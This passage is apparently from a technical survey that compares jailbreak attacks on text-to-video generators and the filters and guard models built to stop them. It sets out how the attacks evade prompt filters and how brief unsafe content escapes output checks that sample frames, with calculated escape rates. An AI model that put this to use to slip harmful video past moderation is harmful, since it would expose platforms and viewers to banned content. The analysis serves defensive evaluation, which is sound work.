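Content that is visible in a single frame would be a fairer test. As judged by GPT-4o, attack success rose by an average of 3.4 points for pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore and disturbing content. It rose by 2.7 points for discrimination, political sensitivity and misinformation, which often depend on what a scene means. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is too small to support a conclusion and would change with a different grouping. The coherent context category rose by 3.5 points, as much as violence or gore. Public figures and copyright rose least, by 1.0 point each, though attacks involving public figures already succeeded 96% of the time on Pika and had almost no room to improve.

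### How much could be chance

Even without any change to the attack, a different sample of 700 prompts would give a somewhat different success rate. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ independent prompts, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The June rate on Open-Sora ($p=0.671$, $n=700$) has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The margin for the difference between two rates from separate samples is wider, about 5 points. The June attack's lead of 11.4 points over the benchmark's prompts is clearly outside that margin, but its gain of 2.7 points over the May version is within it.

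However, treating the two runs as separate samples is probably wrong, because the identical baseline figures suggest that Liu and colleagues used the same 700 prompts both times. If so, only the prompts whose results differed between the runs matter. On Open-Sora, successes rose from 451 to 470, a net gain of 19. If 19 prompts went from failure to success and none went the other way, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The net gain would be the same if 60 went one way and 41 the other, but a split that uneven happens by chance fairly often.

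The threshold for statistical significance at the usual 5% level is about 94 changed results, or 13% of the prompts. The published tables don't show how many results changed. Some results would likely change by chance, because the same prompt doesn't always give the same result. Separate runs of the search may also lead GPT-4o to different wordings.

GPT-4o's judgments gave 56 category scores, for 14 categories on four systems. Between May and June, 45 of them rose, 11 stayed the same and none fell. None of the viewers' scores fell either. This would be surprising if the two runs were independent. If an average of one prompt per category (2% of the total) had changed from success to failure, enough had changed the other way to produce the observed gain, and all these changes were scattered at random, about eight of the 56 scores should have fallen.

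The lack of any decline makes it hard to dismiss the gain as noise, but it could also reflect how Liu and colleagues produced the June results. They may have started from the prompts they found in May, or kept the successful ones and searched again only for the rest. Either approach would make declines rare, and some of the gain would then come from additional searching. They found only marginal improvement after 20 rounds in their own tests, which suggests that extra searching has no large effect, but the gain is small enough that a small effect could still explain part of it. They don't mention the earlier runs in the June text.

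### A success rate that ignores duration

A more basic problem with using these results to judge the frame term is that the attack success rate ignores how long unsafe content lasts. Suppose an operator has banned red balloons, and 60 of 100 videos show one for a quarter of their length. If the frame term kept the balloon on screen throughout those 60 videos, it would have worked as intended, but the success rate would still be 60%.

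The frame term can affect the success rate only indirectly, by steering the search away from harmless videos. These videos usually have few frames that resemble the target description, so they get low scores on the frame term. The caption term already has much the same effect.

Duration could also matter through the judge. In Miao and colleagues' procedure, GPT-4o receives only one frame per second and can miss brief content, so longer-lasting content could turn an apparent failure into a success. The human viewers provide a rough check because they watch the full video and should miss less. If the gain came from better detection by GPT-4o, it should be smaller when humans judge the videos. The average gain was 2.8 points by the viewers' judgment and 2.7 by GPT-4o's, so there is no evidence of this effect, although the numbers are too imprecise to rule out a small one.

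A frame term that succeeds in keeping content on screen could also lower the success rate on some systems, because an output filter that samples frames is more likely to catch content that persists.

The most direct evidence would be the frame ratio of the finished videos, with and without the term. The June search has to calculate this ratio for the videos it scores, but the main text doesn't report an average for any system, so readers can't tell whether the term achieved its immediate purpose of making the target content fill more of the clip.

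### The missing study of the frame weight

Liu and colleagues evidently planned to test the frame weight, $\gamma$, because the June version's ablation section lists it among the settings to be examined. The section then gives results for the block weight, the caption weight, the number of rounds and the use of variants, but the main text has none for $\gamma$.

The supplement may contain a study of $\gamma$, since the June text refers readers there for further results. The June text also leaves out a study of the number of variants, although the same list announces it and it had appeared in full in May. In that study, Liu and colleagues found that success improved up to five variants and then levelled off. The NeurIPS abstract gives only the main gains.

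The comparison that would isolate the term is easy to describe. The two versions amount to two of four possible combinations:

| | Without frame term | With frame term |
|---|---|---|
| May settings | published | not published |
| June settings | not published | published |

Running the June search with $\gamma=0$ and everything else unchanged would fill the lower left cell. Subtracting that result from the published June result would give the term's effect under those settings. Filling the upper right cell too would show whether the effect depends on the other weights.

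A study of this kind would need more than 700 prompts to detect a change in the success rate as small as the one between May and June. With separate samples, each search would need about 4,800 prompts, nearly the whole benchmark, for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.7-point gain at Open-Sora's success rate. Using the same prompts in both searches would reduce this to about 1,100 if only a tenth of the results differed. Frame occupancy would probably show an effect with fewer prompts, because it distinguishes a clip a quarter full of the target content from one entirely full, while the success rate counts each as one success.

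## Counting only lasting content as success

In *TempQ-Jail*, Fang and colleagues report two success rates for each of seven attacks, including DACA and T2V-OptJail. The ordinary rate ignores duration, while the other counts only content that lasts. The difference between them shows how much of each attack's success is short-lived.

### Four conditions

Let $x$ be a target description, $c$ a candidate prompt and $v$ the video it produces. The test uses four yes-or-no values. $G(c)$ is 1 if the prompt passes the filter, $R(v)$ is 1 if the video shows hazardous content, $I(v,x)$ is 1 if the video keeps the original intent, and $P(v)$ is 1 if the content persists. Ordinary and strict success are

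$$y_{\text{ord}} = G(c)\,R(v)\,I(v,x), \qquad y_{\text{strict}} = G(c)\,R(v)\,I(v,x)\,P(v).$$

Suppose an operator has banned balloons, and the target description is "a red balloon over a quiet street". A video of a balloon at a birthday party fails the intent condition. If the balloon appears over the street for just three frames, the video counts as a success under the ordinary definition but probably not under the strict one.

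An attack may submit several prompts for each target. The strict success rate within $B$ queries is the share of the $n$ targets for which at least one of the first $B$ prompts succeeds:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{1\le b\le B}\; y_{\text{strict}}(c_{i,b}).$$

The weak point of the test is $P$, which the main text describes only as a requirement of temporal continuity. It doesn't specify how many frames the content must last, whether a short gap breaks the run, or who or what judged the videos. The description would fit a rule requiring eight consecutive frames, which the flashing balloon clip would fail, but also a rule requiring half the clip's frames, consecutive or not, which it would pass.

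### The test

Fang and colleagues ran all seven attacks on CogVideoX-5B, an open model. They used GPT-4o-mini to allow or block each prompt before it reached the model, and did not filter the output. Each attack had at most ten queries per target, including blocked prompts. Every clip had 17 frames at about eight frames a second, so it lasted roughly two seconds.

Fang and colleagues started with 90 targets from T2VSafetyBench and kept the 70 for which every attack could supply at least ten usable prompts. These cover violence, gore, self-harm, pornography, illegal activity and disturbing content. They include none of the benchmark's three categories about time, so the results concern how long visible harm stays on screen and provide little evidence about harm that exists only in a sequence.

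Four of the attacks in the comparison are newer than T2V-OptJail. SceneSplit, TFM (from *Two Frames Matter*) and BSB (from *Between Safe Boundaries*) exploit the generator's tendency to complete a plausible sequence. SPARK, first published as *VEIL* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2025), suggests the unsafe content without naming it. The table gives success rates in percent, followed by the share of ordinary successes that also meet the strict test.

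| Attack | Ordinary, 10 queries | Strict, 10 queries | Share kept, 10 queries | Share kept, 5 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 72.9 | 61.4 | 84 | 78 |
| T2V-OptJail | 77.1 | 57.1 | 74 | 78 |
| SceneSplit | 35.7 | 24.3 | 68 | 70 |
| SPARK | 25.7 | 21.4 | 83 | 95 |
| TFM | 27.1 | 20.0 | 74 | 69 |
| BSB | 47.1 | 38.6 | 82 | 78 |
| TempQ-Jail | 79.7 | 65.4 | 82 | 77 |

Within ten queries, DACA succeeded on 51 targets by the ordinary measure and on 43 of them by the strict one. T2V-OptJail succeeded on 54 by the ordinary measure and 40 by the strict one. Requiring the content to last therefore puts DACA, which was taken from image generators, ahead of T2V-OptJail, which was designed with a term for temporal consistency.

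### Image attacks and the frame term

When only lasting content counts as success, DACA's success rate falls about as much as T2V-OptJail's at five queries and less at ten. DACA's should fall far more if image attacks typically produced flicker and a frame term prevented it.

The difference at ten queries, eight lost targets versus 14, could easily be chance. The gap is 10 percentage points, which is within the usual 95% margin of about 15 points for two shares of this size. The safer reading is that T2V-OptJail shows no advantage in persistence.

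The category results give little sign of an advantage limited to some kinds of content, which the totals could hide. Within five queries, T2V-OptJail's strict success rate is much higher than DACA's for gore (41% against 7%), but DACA's is higher in each of the other five categories. The published percentages fit five runs over 15 gore targets and 55 others. On those 55, DACA reaches about 53% and T2V-OptJail about 45%. Their near tie overall at five queries (43.4% and 44.3%) comes from DACA's very poor results on gore. Gore is visible in single frames, so a frame term could help there, but it should also help with violence, where the two attacks are almost level at 47% and 49%.

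None of this tests the frame term directly, and it may not test it at all. The term can affect the results only if a search scores finished videos and uses the scores to write better prompts. In the *TempQ-Jail* comparison, each attack's prompts are fixed before the first query. Fang and colleagues don't say whether they ran T2V-OptJail's search beforehand or, if they did, which generator and scoring terms they used. If they only had a language model write prompts in the style of T2V-OptJail, the frame term did not influence the results.

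The budget also rules out the search as Liu and colleagues ran it, since ten queries cover less than two of its 20 rounds.

DACA is affected much less because it never used feedback. Its prompts were written for still images, without regard to duration, and were enough to produce lasting content on most of the targets where they produced the right content, though this does not test an image-style score.

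### The best of ten

The 84% for DACA is a share of targets, not of videos. A target counts as a strict success if one clip in ten is lasting, even if earlier clips were brief. Suppose half of all successful balloon clips are lasting and half are brief. A target with three successful clips then has at least one lasting clip 87.5% of the time, so the share of targets can be high even when many of the successful clips are brief.

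The published figures limit how many of DACA's videos can have shown the right content only briefly. Querying stops at the first strict success, so DACA used about 450 queries for the 70 targets. Subtracting the 43 strict successes and the 72.7% of queries that gave harmless videos leaves about 80 for all other failures. At least eight of these must have produced brief content, because eight targets had only ordinary successes. The right content therefore lasted in between 35% and 84% of the DACA clips that showed it. Fang and colleagues plot brief successes as a separate category, but the figures printed in the text don't narrow the range further.

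The same issue affects the comparison between query budgets. When the budget rises from five queries to ten, DACA gains about 12 ordinary successes and nearly 13 strict ones, while T2V-OptJail gains 14 ordinary successes and nine strict ones. DACA's later prompts mostly produced lasting content, including on targets where earlier prompts had produced only brief content. T2V-OptJail's later prompts more often added targets with only brief content. The reason for this difference is unclear, and with numbers this small it may be due to chance.

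### Where the queries fail

Making hazardous content last is a minor obstacle compared with getting any at all, since harmless videos were by far the most common failure for DACA, SceneSplit, SPARK and TFM. The filter blocked none of TFM's prompts, but only 2.2% of TFM's queries were strict successes. The filter blocked 12.7% of TempQ-Jail's queries, yet 11.0% of all TempQ-Jail queries were strict successes.

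The calculation used for DACA gives a strict success on about 9.6% of its queries, and the same calculation gives about 9.0% for T2V-OptJail, 5.0% for BSB, 2.8% for SceneSplit and 2.5% for SPARK. Applied to TFM and TempQ-Jail, it reproduces the published 2.2% and 11.0%. These rates give more weight to difficult targets, because an easy target contributes only one or two queries, while one on which the attack never succeeds contributes all ten.

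So the best way for an attacker with ten queries to raise strict success on this model is to find prompts that produce the hazard at all. If all of TFM's ordinary successes had lasted, its strict success rate would have risen from 20.0% to 27.1%, still less than half of DACA's.

### Predicting persistence before the query

TempQ-Jail is the only attack in the comparison known to use an estimate of persistence, which is one of the predictions in its ranking score. It has the highest strict success rate, 65.4%, but it leads DACA by only 4.0 percentage points, or fewer than three of the 70 targets.

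TempQ-Jail's successes are no more likely to last than those of the other attacks. At ten queries, 82% of them last, compared with 84% for DACA, and at five queries, 77% last, compared with 78%. If its predictions help, they seem to do so by letting it find the right content more often.

The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the persistence prediction, because it never removes that prediction alone. Removing the whole module that estimates each prompt's value lowers strict success within ten queries from 65.4% to 57.8%, the largest drop for any of the three modules. Fang and colleagues also give only strict success rates for the reduced versions, so readers can't tell whether the share of lasting successes changed.

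TempQ-Jail also had data from 450 earlier queries on other targets, which the other methods lacked. It used this data to train its prediction models, and the queries don't count towards the limit of ten per target. Including them more than doubles its total of roughly 420 queries for the 70 test targets, though an attacker with many targets could spread the extra queries across them.

TempQ-Jail also leads on two further measures in the paper. The first is the strict success rate averaged over all budgets from one to ten, where it scores 0.469 and the next best attack, T2V-OptJail, scores 0.425. The second is the average number of queries until the first strict success, with a failure counted as 11, where it needs 6.3 and the best rivals need 6.8. The second number is always 11 minus ten times the first, so they are the same result on two scales, not separate evidence.

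### Two seconds is a short time to last

A clip of 17 frames gives content little time to disappear. Suppose a red balloon is in view for the first second and a half. It would appear in 12 of the 17 frames, or 71% of the clip, but in only 30% of a five-second clip, the length Ying and colleagues use. If content had to stay in view for half the clip to count as persistent, the balloon would pass in the 17-frame clip and fail in the five-second one.

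Slow drift is even harder to see at this length. A balloon that takes four seconds to become a lamp is still mostly a balloon after two seconds. The high shares in the table may therefore reflect the length of the clips as much as the attacks, and they shouldn't be applied to products that generate longer videos.

The short clips probably hurt the attacks that depend on a sequence. SceneSplit divides a story into two to five scenes. Five equal scenes in a 17-frame clip get three or four frames each, which is less than half a second. SceneSplit has the lowest share of lasting successes at ten queries, 17 of 25 targets, as one would expect if its content filled only a fraction of the clip. BSB and TFM need a beginning, a transition and an end, so short clips should hurt them too. TFM keeps 74%, but BSB keeps 82%, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

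### A different ranking on commercial systems

Peng and colleagues tested BSB on Veo 3.1, Sora 2, Seedance and Kling v1, with 700 prompts from all 14 categories of T2VSafetyBench. GPT-5 judged one frame per second, and the content did not have to last for an attack to count as a success. The table shows ordinary success rates in percent.

| | Benchmark's own prompts | DACA | SceneSplit | BSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
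| Veo 3.1 | 39.2 | 20.7 | 56.0 | 69.6 |
| Sora 2 | 32.7 | 16.7 | 52.3 | 60.4 |
| Seedance | 36.1 | 18.4 | 51.4 | 61.3 |
| Kling v1 | 35.3 | 18.1 | 56.0 | 64.6 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.6% over the strongest baseline, which is SceneSplit on every system. The average lead is about 10 percentage points.

BSB beats SceneSplit by 36.5 points on pornography, averaged over the four systems. Its lead is smaller where the harm depends on time, at 10 points on coherent context and 5 on dynamic variation, and it trails by 3.5 points on sequential action. In an ablation on Veo 3.1, success fell from 69.6% to 45.2% without the step that describes a state before and a state after the harmful event. This is good evidence that exploiting the generator's continuity makes the attack stronger, but no evidence that the resulting content lasts. The attack is designed to place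 that content between two harmless states.

*Between Safe Boundaries* includes no results for T2V-OptJail, even though Jiayang Liu, T2V-OptJail's first author, co-wrote both papers. Its ranking therefore can't confirm or contradict where *TempQ-Jail* places T2V-OptJail.

The three attacks tested in both papers are BSB, SceneSplit and DACA. BSB does better than SceneSplit in both rankings. DACA comes last in one ranking, below even the benchmark's unmodified prompts, but beats BSB and SceneSplit in the other.

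### Why the rankings disagree

The choice of generator doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the two papers rank DACA and SPARK in opposite order on the same model, CogVideoX-5B. Ying and colleagues' averages were 35% for DACA, 47% for the benchmark's own prompts and 50% for the newer attack, SPARK. *TempQ-Jail* reports an ordinary success rate of 72.9% for DACA and 25.7% for SPARK.

The selection of categories does not explain it either. *TempQ-Jail* leaves out categories such as copyright and public figures, where most attacks do badly. Averaging Ying and colleagues' CogVideoX-5B results over the five categories the papers share raises DACA to about 50% and SPARK to 73%, which widens the gap between them.

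Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as one attempt. *TempQ-Jail* counts a target as a success if any of ten prompts works. Peng and colleagues' average for DACA is 18.5%. If ten independent prompts each had that chance, at least one would work for 87% of targets. Real prompts for the same target aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, which makes DACA's 72.9% unsurprising.

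The most likely cause of the other attacks' low scores is their loss of feedback. *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* gives SceneSplit up to 15 attempts per target and lets it revise the prompt after each one. Under those conditions, its success rates are 68.6% to 84.1% on five commercial systems. SPARK's search can use up to nine videos, and BSB's full search used an average of 2.46 on Veo 3.1. With fixed lists, none of the three can adjust after a failed attempt. But TFM, which rewrites a prompt without feedback, does just as badly, so the loss of feedback can't fully explain the low scores.

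The results also depend on the text filter. Fang and colleagues describe theirs as a surface-level check for explicit wording, which DACA is well suited to evade because it splits a description into indirect pieces. When Ying and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen prompts for harmful intent on four commercial systems, DACA's success rate fell to between 4% and 10%, while SPARK still succeeded 14% to 30% of the time. DACA might have ranked much lower in *TempQ-Jail* with a stronger text filter.

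Reimplementing an attack adds further uncertainty. Peng and colleagues' version of SceneSplit reaches 52.3% on Sora 2 and 56.0% on Kling, while its inventors report 68.6% and 78.6%. Part of the gap exists because the inventors left out three categories in which attacks tend to fail. Over the remaining 11, Peng and colleagues' figures rise to 61.1% on Sora 2 and 65.6% on Kling, still 7.5 and 13 points below the inventors' results.

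Even closely related papers differ by this much. Chen and colleagues, two of whom also led the work on SPARK, compare TFM with SPARK on four commercial systems and report that TFM leads by up to 12 points. They give averages of 44% to 48% for SPARK, but the earlier SPARK paper reports 52% to 60% on the same systems. Compared with those higher figures, TFM ties on two systems and loses on the other two. The two papers give identical averages for the three other baselines, so a general change in the systems or the judge probably didn't cause the difference.

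Chen and colleagues' rule for success is also nearly the opposite of the strict test. They sample a frame every half second and count the whole video as unsafe if any sampled frame is, so one flagged frame out of about ten is enough in a five-second clip. They acknowledge that this may overcount borderline cases and miss content that falls between samples. Requiring unsafe content to persist would probably eliminate some of TFM's successes on commercial systems, as it did on CogVideoX-5B, where the number of successful targets fell from 19 to 14.

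These explanations don't account for one discrepancy, in the gore results on CogVideoX-5B. Ying and colleagues found gore to be DACA's best category, at 72%, while Fang and colleagues found it to be the worst, at 7% within five queries. SPARK's success rate for gore drops from 100% in the first study to 0% in the second. The filter can't have caused most of that drop, because nearly nine in ten of SPARK's queries passed it and produced safe videos. Either the two teams' prompts produced very different clips from the same model, or their judges classify gore differently. Because the judge also determines whether content persists, a difference between judges would affect every strict success rate in the table.

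## How output filters respond to lasting and to brief content

When Fang and colleagues tested attacks on CogVideoX-5B, they filtered only the prompts, so keeping unsafe content on screen longer did not make an attack more likely to be blocked. If a service also checks finished videos, filling more frames with unsafe content makes the attack harder to hide.

### The chance of escaping a frame check

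Suppose an operator has banned red balloons. The output filter draws $k$ frames independently at random and rejects the clip if it recognises a balloon in any of them. Let $q$ be the clip's occupancy and $d$ the probability that the filter recognises a balloon in a frame that shows one. Each sampled frame then leads to a rejection with probability $qd$, and the clip escapes with probability

$$(1-qd)^k.$$

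With five frames and $d=0.8$, a clip with an occupancy of 0.2 escapes 42% of the time, while a clip with an occupancy of 0.8 escapes only 0.6% of the time. The table also gives the chance of escape for larger samples.

| Occupancy | 5 frames | 10 frames | 20 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | under 0.01% | almost 0 |

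Five frames are plenty for content that fills most of a clip. Denser sampling pays off when the content is brief.

Such a filter can reverse the effect of T2V-OptJail's frame term. If a blocked clip counts as having no matching frames, the expected frame ratio is the occupancy times the chance of escaping the filter. This is 0.084 for the clip with an occupancy of 0.2 and 0.005 for the one with 0.8, so the brief clip scores higher on average. A defender should expect matching content in the clips that get through to be briefer than in those the generator produced, and a filter's good record against lasting content is little guide to how well it blocks brief content.

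If a filter samples frames at even intervals, it will sample any content that stays on screen for at least one interval. An operator can therefore set the interval to the length of the shortest appearance the filter must not skip. But the filter may still fail to recognise content it has sampled, and it has only one chance to recognise content that appears in a single sample.

### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

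The formula assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for video. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a filter that misses the balloon in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

At the other extreme, the filter recognises the balloon either in every frame that shows it, with probability $d$, or in none. The chance of escape is then

$$(1-d)+d(1-q)^k.$$

With the same numbers as before, the brief clip escapes 46% of the time and the lasting clip 20%. The brief clip is still more likely to escape, but by a factor of about two instead of 70. Sampling more frames cannot bring the escape rate below 20%, because the filter cannot detect the balloon in a fifth of all clips. Real filters fall between these two cases. If $d$ varies from clip to clip, using its average in the first formula always underestimates the escape rate for a filter that samples more than one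 frame.

*T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defending text-to-video systems, reports a result that seems to show a filter missing brief content. They ran 280 prompts from T2VSafetyBench on CogVideoX and checked ten evenly spaced frames of each video with an image classifier. Attack success fell only from 55.6% to 54.9%. They attribute the weakness of such checks to harmful content that appears in just a few frames.

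Brief content alone can't explain a drop that small. The filter stopped about 1.3% of the successful attacks, so by the first formula $qd$ was roughly 0.0013. Even if the harmful content filled only one frame in 50, the classifier would have recognised it in only about 6% of the frames that showed it. The drop amounts to just two prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a classifier able to recognise the harmful content would have stopped far more. The one used was an open-source detector of "not safe for work" images, while the benchmark's 14 categories include copyright and misinformation. On Open-Sora, the same check lowered success more, from 52.9% to 43.8%.

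Larger models can also miss harmful content. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, found that five video language models usually left harmful content out of their summaries, even when it was clearly visible in every frame. Giving the models more frames won't fix this, but adding a second check that works differently might, provided it doesn't fail on the same clips.

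### The price of looking at every frame

*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its Cosmos video models, describes a filter that checks every frame of a generated video. The filter runs a small classifier on each frame's embedding and flags the whole video if the classifier finds any frame unsafe. NVIDIA trained the classifier on frames from real and generated videos. A vision-language model labeled the frames, and people checked some of the labels. A separate step blurs faces.

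The paper calls the balance between missed content and false alarms a major challenge, and the any-frame rule makes that balance harder to strike. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless frame with probability $f$, independently of the others, a harmless clip of $k$ checked frames triggers a false alarm with probability $1-(1-f)^k$. With $f=0.01$, that is 4.9% for five frames and 70% for all 120 frames of a five-second clip. Even with $f=0.001$, it is 11% for 120 frames. Correlated errors lower these rates, since a classifier that accepts one frame of a quiet street will probably accept the others. Still, a threshold that works for five frames may cause far too many false alarms when the filter checks 120.

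One way to reduce false alarms is to reject a clip only if at least two sampled frames look unsafe. With five frames and $f=0.01$, this cuts the false alarm rate from 4.9% to 0.1%. But with $d=0.8$ and independent errors, it raises the escape rate from 42% to 82% for the clip with an occupancy of 0.2, and from 0.6% to 6% for the clip with an occupancy of 0.8. The rule therefore protects harmless videos but lets through more unsafe ones, mostly those with brief content. Having a slower model or a person check each flagged frame more strictly avoids this tradeoff.

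### T2VShield

Liang and colleagues' defense works before and after generation and needs no access to the generator. A language model first works out what the prompt means and what its author may intend. It then lists the risky elements and rewrites the prompt without them, guided by similar safe and unsafe examples from a stored collection. If the rewritten prompt still looks risky, the system refuses it.

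After generation, T2VShield examines the video on three timescales: the whole clip, overlapping stretches of about 15 frames, and overlapping stretches of about five. For each stretch, an image classifier checks sampled frames, and a second model writes a caption, which is checked separately. T2VShield rejects the video if either check flags any stretch. The short stretches make brief content more likely to be sampled, and the captions could reveal an event that no single frame shows.

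The table gives attack success rates in percent on benchmark prompts, as judged by GPT-4o.

| | No added defense | GPT-4o as output check | T2VShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora | 52.9 | 41.9 | 17.2 |
| Pika | 31.3 | 28.4 | 14.7 |
| Luma | 28.7 | 22.9 | 14.2 |
| Kling | 75.5 | 73.7 | 9.1 |

Human viewers largely agreed, with a drop from 56.0% to 19.6% on Open-Sora. Kling shows by far the largest drop, but its starting point is unusual. When T2V-OptJail tested the same benchmark's prompts on Kling, they succeeded only 29.3% of the time.

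The middle column is odd because GPT-4o also judged which attacks succeeded. As an output check, it should have blocked most of the videos it later labeled unsafe. Either its labels vary a good deal from run to run, or the two checks used different instructions.

Most of T2VShield's protection comes from processing the prompt rather than checking the video. In an ablation on Open-Sora, simple rewriting left attack success at 51.1%. Reasoning about the prompt with the help of stored examples lowered it to 29.7%, about three quarters of the total improvement over simple rewriting, and adding the output check lowered it to 22.4%. That final figure should match the 17.2% in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The ablation also tests the output check only as a whole, so it can't show whether three timescales work better than one.

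T2VShield took 1,700.8 seconds for 100 videos on one H100 processor, or 17 seconds each. The ten-frame classifier took 3.3 seconds and the GPT-4o check took 5.2.

Liang and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate, so an operator can't tell how many ordinary users would get a refusal. They did measure the quality of videos from 300 harmless prompts, which stayed close to that of the undefended system. The false-alarm rate matters because, under the any-alarm rule, one false alarm is enough to reject a video. A 120-frame clip has 33 stretches even without overlap, and two checks on each give 66 chances of a false alarm. At 0.1% per check, 6% of harmless videos would fail, again assuming independent errors.

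Retraining the generator looked better when measured by attack success alone. One retraining method lowered attack success to zero on CogVideoX, but it also lowered the CLIP similarity between harmless prompts and their videos from 0.299 to 0.145. Few operators would accept a model that can no longer generate what people ask for.

### Guard models that judge whole clips

A single frame cannot show that a balloon is deflating. If a policy bans deflating balloons, $d$ is therefore zero for a frame classifier, and the escape rate is 100% however many frames it checks. Enforcing the ban requires a filter that analyzes the frames in order.

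A single frame can also be ambiguous when the prompt is clear. In *SafeGen-Bench*, a starting picture of hands next to a knife can lead to a video of cooking or of self-harm, depending on the prompt. In three categories, including self-harm, guards that checked the prompt did better than guards that checked the starting picture. An output filter that receives the prompt along with the video has more information, though the prompt may also bias it.

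Tools for judging whole videos are new. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes safeguards for video generators as far less developed than those for language models. Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) introduced one of the first dedicated video guards in *SafeWatch*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model to check a video against written safety rules and explain its verdict.

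SafeWatch uses a small network to divide the video into events, and the guard then checks one frame from each. Chen, Pinto and their colleagues found that sampling evenly risks missing critical moments, while checking every frame is wasteful. Their method suits a balloon that appears briefly between two other scenes, since it would get a frame of its own. It is less suited to a deflating balloon, because the guard receives only one frame of the deflation if the whole of it counts as one event.

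In the SafeWatch paper's own test on generated videos, SafeWatch averaged 72.0% accuracy, compared with 44.8% for GPT-4o and 22.9% for LlavaGuard, an image guard that checked frames one by one. SafeWatch had the advantage of training on data from the same collection. It took 3.9 seconds per video.

*SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) is designed to save computing time by reasoning at length only about difficult videos. A small classifier first gives a quick verdict based on the internal state of a vision-language model that has processed the video. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.9, the model receives a caption for each frame and reasons step by step before deciding. The system took an average of 1.76 seconds per video on a B200 processor.

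Nahin and colleagues tested several guards on SafeWatch's generated videos and scored harmless videos separately. The first column below averages each guard's results over the six unsafe categories, and the second gives its false alarm rate, the share of harmless videos it put in an unsafe category.

| | Unsafe videos in the right category (%) | Harmless videos flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLens | 76.2 | 20.5 |
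| SafeLens, quick verdict only | 70.7 | 12.4 |
| SafeWatch | 54.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.9 | 11.5 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 41.2 | 14.7 |

The first column understates how much a guard would block, since it still blocks a violent video that it labels "abuse". SafeWatch scores lower here than in its own paper, partly because the older test included harmless videos in the unsafe categories, and correct answers on those videos raised the average.

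A false-alarm rate of 20.5% is too high for automatic rejection on most services. If one video in 100 is unsafe, SafeLens would flag about 2,030 harmless videos out of every 10,000 it screens, or at least 20 for every unsafe video it catches. SafeWatch would flag about 910 harmless ones. Ordinary traffic may be easier to judge than this test set, but a guard like SafeLens is better suited to choosing videos for a second look. Its slower stage is also somewhat questionable, since it adds about five points in the first column and eight in the second.

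SafeLens samples at most one frame per second, so a five-second clip yields about five frames. Better reasoning raises $d$ but doesn't help detect content that falls between samples. It also helps little if a balloon deflates in under a second, because at most one sampled frame can capture the event. The main results for SafeWatch and SafeLens don't separate lasting content from brief content, or visible objects from events that depend on order, so the averages don't show which of these the guards handle well.

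A defender's cheapest sensible option is probably to run a light classifier on every frame and a slower model on sequences of closely spaced frames. The classifier would catch visible content even if it is brief, and the slower model would check for events. Nobody has published results for that exact combination that include false alarms, so an operator would have to test it on its own videos.

### Tests against an attack that scores time

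The papers on T2VShield, SafeWatch and SafeLens do not test their defenses against an attack whose score includes a term for time. T2VShield was tested on fixed prompts, and SafeWatch and SafeLens were tested on collections of finished videos. The T2VShield team had little chance to use such an attack, because their paper appeared in April 2025, a month before the first version of T2V-OptJail, although Jiayang Liu is a joint first author of T2VShield and the first author of T2V-OptJail.

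The closest thing to such a test is T2V-OptJail's run on Open-Sora, where Liu and colleagues added an output filter that checked sampled frames. The attack still succeeded on 67.1% of targets. If the filter worked like the five-frame example, each target got one attempt, and the content filled the same share of every clip, that share could have been only about a tenth. Either the content was very brief, which would mean the frame term had failed, or the filter seldom recognised it. The second seems likelier, because ten-frame classification achieved little in Liang and colleagues' tests. Repeated attempts may also have helped, which is a reason for operators to limit how often an account can retry after a rejection.

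The missing comparison of T2V-OptJail's search with and without the frame term would also show how an output filter responds, provided the filter stayed the same. Researchers would need to record which filter stopped each clip, the occupancy of passed and rejected clips, and how often the filter recognised the content in frames that showed it. If the filter recognises the content reliably, adding the frame term should lead to more rejections. If rejections don't increase, the operator has found content that the classifier fails to recognise, and sampling more frames won't fix that.
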